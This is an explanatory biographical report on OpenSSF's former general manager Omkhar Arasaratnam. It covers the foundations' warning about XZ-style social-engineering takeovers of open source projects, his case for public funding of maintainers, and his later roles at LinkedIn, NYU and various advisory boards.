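Two weeks after his first statement on XZ, Arasaratnam warned that the attack might not be isolated. He wrote the warning with Robin Bender Ginn, executive director of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts projects in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. The foundation had received several similar emails under different names, asking it to update a popular project to fix "any critical vulnerabilities" without saying what they were. Whoever sent them also wanted to become a maintainer of the project, despite having done little work on it.

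In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering Takeovers*, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) wrote that OpenJS had given none of these people privileged access. OpenJS staff had also seen a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects it did not host, and had reported their concerns to CISA.

The warning told maintainers to be suspicious of persistent strangers who asked for more access, unknown accounts that vouched for them, code that was hard to read, and pressure to skip a review. It also advised them to notice how a conversation made them feel, since an attacker may try to make a maintainer feel inadequate or guilty, much as Kumar and Ens had done to Collin.

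It then recommended measures such as two-factor login, limits on who can publish a release, periodic checks on who has access, and a second developer to review each change. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam admitted that these would not stop a determined social engineering attack, which works by manipulating people. Some of the advice is also hard for the projects most at risk to follow. A lone maintainer has nobody to do the second review, and Collin came to trust Tan through looking for help.

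The public evidence for a second attack was thin. The two foundations did not name the projects or identify the senders, and they based their comparison with XZ on similar behaviour. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, repeated their description of the emails. Warning people early was still sensible, because a maintainer loses little by checking a stranger more carefully.

### The case for more money

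Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam called good support for maintainers the "primary deterrent" to such attacks. They wrote that small teams or single developers ran many JavaScript projects, while companies depended on the work and contributed very little back. They wanted other governments to learn from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which uses public money to maintain and secure open source software. The fund requires detailed reports from the projects it supports and has technical staff who can adapt a security proposal to each one. They saw public funding of this kind as an addition to private funding such as Alpha-Omega's. OpenJS received money from both programmes, so it was not a neutral judge of either.

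In September 2024 Arasaratnam told OpenSSF that, "as a taxpaying American citizen", he would love to see an American version of the fund. He called it a lofty goal two months before a presidential election. He told companies and governments "Y'all need to step up", but said many organisations, large and small, already made good contributions.

To show how much was at stake, he cited a study by his friend Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School. He said that just over $4 billion went into building, sustaining and contributing to open source, and that this investment provided about $8.8 trillion in value. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, does give both figures, but the first estimates what it would cost to pay programmers to rewrite the most widely used open source software once, not what was invested in it. The $8.8 trillion is what companies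 would have to spend if open source did not exist and each had to write the software it uses for itself.

The second figure is about 2,000 times the first, mainly because thousands of companies use the same code. This supports part of Arasaratnam's argument, that paying to improve a shared component once can benefit everyone who uses it. But the figures don't show how much money maintainers receive, how much more they need or what return a new grant would bring.

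More money might have helped Collin, who was overworked and unpaid, but it would not necessarily have stopped Tan, who offered competent help for free and could have applied for a paid position. Arasaratnam said that "not all of our problems are financial", and hoped that dealing with the financial and technical problems would make the rest easier to solve.

Of his other worries, the biggest was "Balkanization", meaning that the community, companies and governments would retreat into separate groups and leave gaps for attackers. He also thought individual projects could become closed to new ideas, and he criticised the "intellectual hazing" that drives newcomers away. After the XZ backdoor, maintainers had to balance openness to newcomers against caution. A project can follow both his advice to welcome people and his warning about strangers only if it accepts patches from anyone but takes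 much longer to grant control over releases.

### The podcast

Arasaratnam also hosted OpenSSF's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (SOSS stands for "secure open source software"). OpenSSF promised discussions of vulnerability management, threat assessment and the overlap between AI and security. Interviews usually ended with quick questions about topics like text editors and spicy food. Robinson, the TAC's chair, became co-host in June 2024. In his introductory episode, Robinson said companies had to understand that open source moved at a different speed and did not stop for their month-end change freezes (OpenSSF, 2024).

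Several guests were OpenSSF leaders, including Gupta and Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business and a member of the foundation's board. The conversation with Russinovich is the clearest example of Arasaratnam discussing AI in this job. According to OpenSSF, they talked about how to make a model "unlearn" the Harry Potter books, the pros and cons of AI hallucinations, and whether AI could make open source software more secure.

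In 2024, Russinovich thought AI was "still a ways away" from taking over coding completely. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. He also argued that aspiring engineers should still learn to program, because when something goes wrong, someone who understands the underlying code will be more effective than someone who can only write prompts.

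## When did he leave OpenSSF, and what other roles has he held?

Arasaratnam left OpenSSF between his last board meeting, in August 2024, and 17 September, when OpenSSF published his farewell interview with Robinson. They recorded it about two months before the US presidential election, so probably in early September. He was already using some "recently-found free time" to learn programming languages, which suggests that he had stopped working full time by then, after about sixteen months in the job.

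Neither man gave a reason for the departure or named his next employer. OpenSSF wrote that he was moving on to "the next chapter of his occupational journey", and Arasaratnam said he would be cheering from the sidelines. He had worked at four banks in eight years, so a sixteen-month stay was not very unusual for him.

### Who ran OpenSSF next

By December 2024, Todd Moore, the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for operations, was also OpenSSF's Interim General Manager, according to OpenSSF's annual report for that year. He wrote the General Manager's letter in the report and did not mention Arasaratnam. By then, Robinson had given up the chair of the Technical Advisory Council to join the staff as Chief Security Architect.

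Steve Fernandez had taken over permanently by 11 March 2025, when OpenSSF (2025) quoted him as General Manager in an announcement about a policy summit in Washington. In a podcast episode that OpenSSF released on 15 April, he said he had been there for a month. He probably started in late February or early March, about six months after Arasaratnam left.

Fernandez had spent 30 years in corporate IT. He had been chief technology officer at Coca-Cola, AIG and L'Oréal, and then chief information officer at NCR Voyix. He heard about the OpenSSF job from a friend of a friend and discussed it with Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation. Like Arasaratnam, he came from large companies. He described himself as a user of open source, while Arasaratnam had also written patches for it.

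His plans were similar to Arasaratnam's in 2023. After an assessment in his first month, he wanted clearer priorities, more methodical processes and closer work with both companies and developers. "We just got to get efficient," he said. He also continued the foundation's work with government through the Washington summit, which covered AI security, the software supply chain and policy on the use of open source. He was still General Manager in March 2026, when the Linux Foundation announced new OpenSSF members in *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*.

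### LinkedIn

Arasaratnam joined LinkedIn in October 2024, according to a copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, which cites a SecurityWeek column on job changes for the week of 7 October. On 10 October, the Toronto security conference SecTor (2024) announced him as a keynote speaker and listed his current position as guest lecturer at New York University (NYU). By 30 October, SecTor described him as "Distinguished Engineer for Security at LinkedIn".

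He was LinkedIn's first distinguished engineer for information security, according to ELC's *Fireside Chat with Omkhar Arasaratnam, LinkedIn's Distinguished Engineer for InfoSec* (2025). ELC, a network for engineering leaders, held the event at LinkedIn's New York office, so the company had a good chance to correct the title if it was wrong. ELC said his career had taken him from individual contributor to senior management and back.

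Many technology companies have separate management and technical career ladders for experienced engineers. Managers hire and assess staff, control a budget and answer for what their teams deliver, while engineers on the technical ladder take on harder design problems that affect more of the company. A distinguished engineer is near the top of the technical ladder, often at a rank similar to director or vice president, so moving from management to such a post isn't necessarily a demotion.

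The daily work is different, though. Suppose a company wants to stop its programmers from using unchecked open source packages. A manager can assign a team to build a checking system and move money from another project to pay for it. A distinguished engineer would more likely design the system, test whether it slows programmers down, and persuade the teams that run the company's build tools to adopt it. If they refuse, the engineer has to improve the design or ask an executive to step in.

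This was a big change from Google, where Arasaratnam says his organisation had about 300 people, but a smaller one from OpenSSF. The staff page in OpenSSF's 2024 annual report listed 16 people, including Moore and support staff. As General Manager, Arasaratnam already depended on persuading engineers who worked for other organisations.

LinkedIn has a separate executive in charge of security. In August 2024 it appointed Lea Kissner, Twitter's former security chief, as chief information security officer, according to SecurityWeek. It is unclear whether Arasaratnam reports to Kissner.

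Little is public about what he works on. According to the Wikipedia entry, he has focused on "software supply chain risk and platform security", which would suit his experience. But the entry cites SecTor's announcement of 30 October for this, and the announcement gives only his job title.

### The SecTor keynote

Arasaratnam gave his keynote on the XZ Utils backdoor at SecTor on 24 October 2024. SecTor is part of the Black Hat group of security conferences, and its organizers describe it as Canada's largest cybersecurity conference. About 5,000 people attended that year. His was the second of two keynotes, after one by Leigh Honeywell, whose company Tall Poppy helps employers protect staff from online harassment.

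In the abstract, which appears in Thinkst's *The XZ-Utils Backdoor* (2024), Arasaratnam said he would separate the attack into its technical and social engineering components. The abstract mentioned the "binary artifacts" that hid the code and the "sock puppet accounts", or false identities. He also planned to discuss better security and engineering practices, and the "societal change" needed to make such attacks less likely.

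In April he had told reporters that the attack was "a people problem", but the abstract gives about equal weight to the technical and social sides. He hoped only to make future attacks "less likely".

### Talks and interviews since 2024

The ELC event took place on the evening of 16 April 2025. The programme covered security designs that allow innovation while meeting regulations, what banks and technology companies could learn from each other, software supply chain risks, and advice on moving between management and technical work. Arasaratnam had by then made that move in both directions.

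Another version of the programme, ELC's *Roundtable with Omkhar Arasaratnam, InfoSec Distinguished Engineer at LinkedIn*, included how to build and run secure applications "in the age of AI" among its topics. The organisers wrote both programmes, which are therefore evidence of the planned topics but not of his opinions about them.

He also appeared in *Episode 35* of The Defender's Journal, a podcast about careers in cybersecurity. The episode page, which was online by 28 July 2026, describes him as a distinguished engineer at LinkedIn. The page is undated and the interview could be months older, so it is weak evidence of where he worked in the summer of 2026.

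According to the episode description, Arasaratnam did factory work and worked as a DJ before his career in technology. His LinkedIn profile starts with IBM in 1998 and leaves out both jobs. The episode's topics included why careers "are rarely ladders", analysis paralysis, mentoring, and how the work changes when a system has millions of users.

He also discussed the difference between advisers and operators. A security adviser can recommend that a company shut down a risky system, but an operator also has to keep the service running. Arasaratnam has done both. His architecture board at Deutsche Bank challenged projects that other people ran, and his group at JPMorgan Chase ran the bank's encryption systems.

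### New York University

Arasaratnam's longest-running side roles with known start dates are at Data443 and NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. In 2021, while working at Google, he co-founded the S&K Scholarship for cybersecurity graduate students at Tandon. The school announced that year's recipients on 1 April.

The Org's directory entry, *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, lists three other NYU roles. He is a senior fellow at the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, where he advises and does research. He is a guest lecturer on the graduate course in applied cryptography, a subject he knows from managing encryption keys at JPMorgan Chase. He also mentors students on their final projects in a master's programme on cybersecurity risk and strategy. The Org gives no dates for these roles, but SecTor confirms that he was lecturing by October 2024.

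He came to university teaching through his work rather than an academic career. According to a second version of the directory entry, also titled *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, he studied at Seneca Polytechnic, a college in Toronto, from 2000 to 2002. He worked in technical support at IBM for most of that time.

### Start-ups and advisory boards

According to its own announcement, Data443 appointed him to its advisory board in July 2020. The company's business was close to his data protection work at JPMorgan Chase. The Org also lists him as an adviser to Team8, an Israeli group that creates and invests in cybersecurity companies, but gives no dates.

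The evidence for his other start-up roles is weaker. The French financial site Zonebourse, in its profile *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, links him to SOC Prime, an American security analytics company, from September 2021 and to an Israeli company run by Yoni Shohet from October 2021. It lists him as "Corporate Officer/Principal" at both, but he had a full-time job at Google, so he was more likely an adviser or investor. The site uses the same label for his Linux Foundation job, which it dates to 10 May 2023, the day the job was announced, although he started on 1 May. Its start-up dates may therefore be announcement dates too.

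NYU's profile, *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, calls him an "Investor, Advisor and General Manager, OpenSSF". That supports the claim that he invests, but it doesn't establish which companies he has invested in or how much.

| Role | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data443 advisory board | From July 2020 | Confirmed by Data443 |
| S&K Scholarship | From 2021 | NYU announced the recipients |
| SOC Prime, role unclear | From September 2021 | Zonebourse only |
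| Yoni Shohet's company, role unclear | From October 2021 | Zonebourse only |
| NYU advisory council | By September 2024 | Confirmed by NYU |
| NYU guest lecturer | By October 2024 | SecTor and The Org |
| NYU senior fellow | Start date unknown | The Org and Wikipedia, which cites NYU |
| NYU capstone mentor | Start date unknown | The Org |
| Team8 adviser | Start date unknown | The Org |

### Out-of-date profiles

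Several biographies still describe Arasaratnam as General Manager of OpenSSF, including NYU's profile, his speaker profile at the RSA Conference (a large security event), and SC Media's *Omkhar Arasaratnam*, which also misnames the foundation as the "Open Source Software Foundation". These pages are still useful for identifying his earlier employers, but not his current job.
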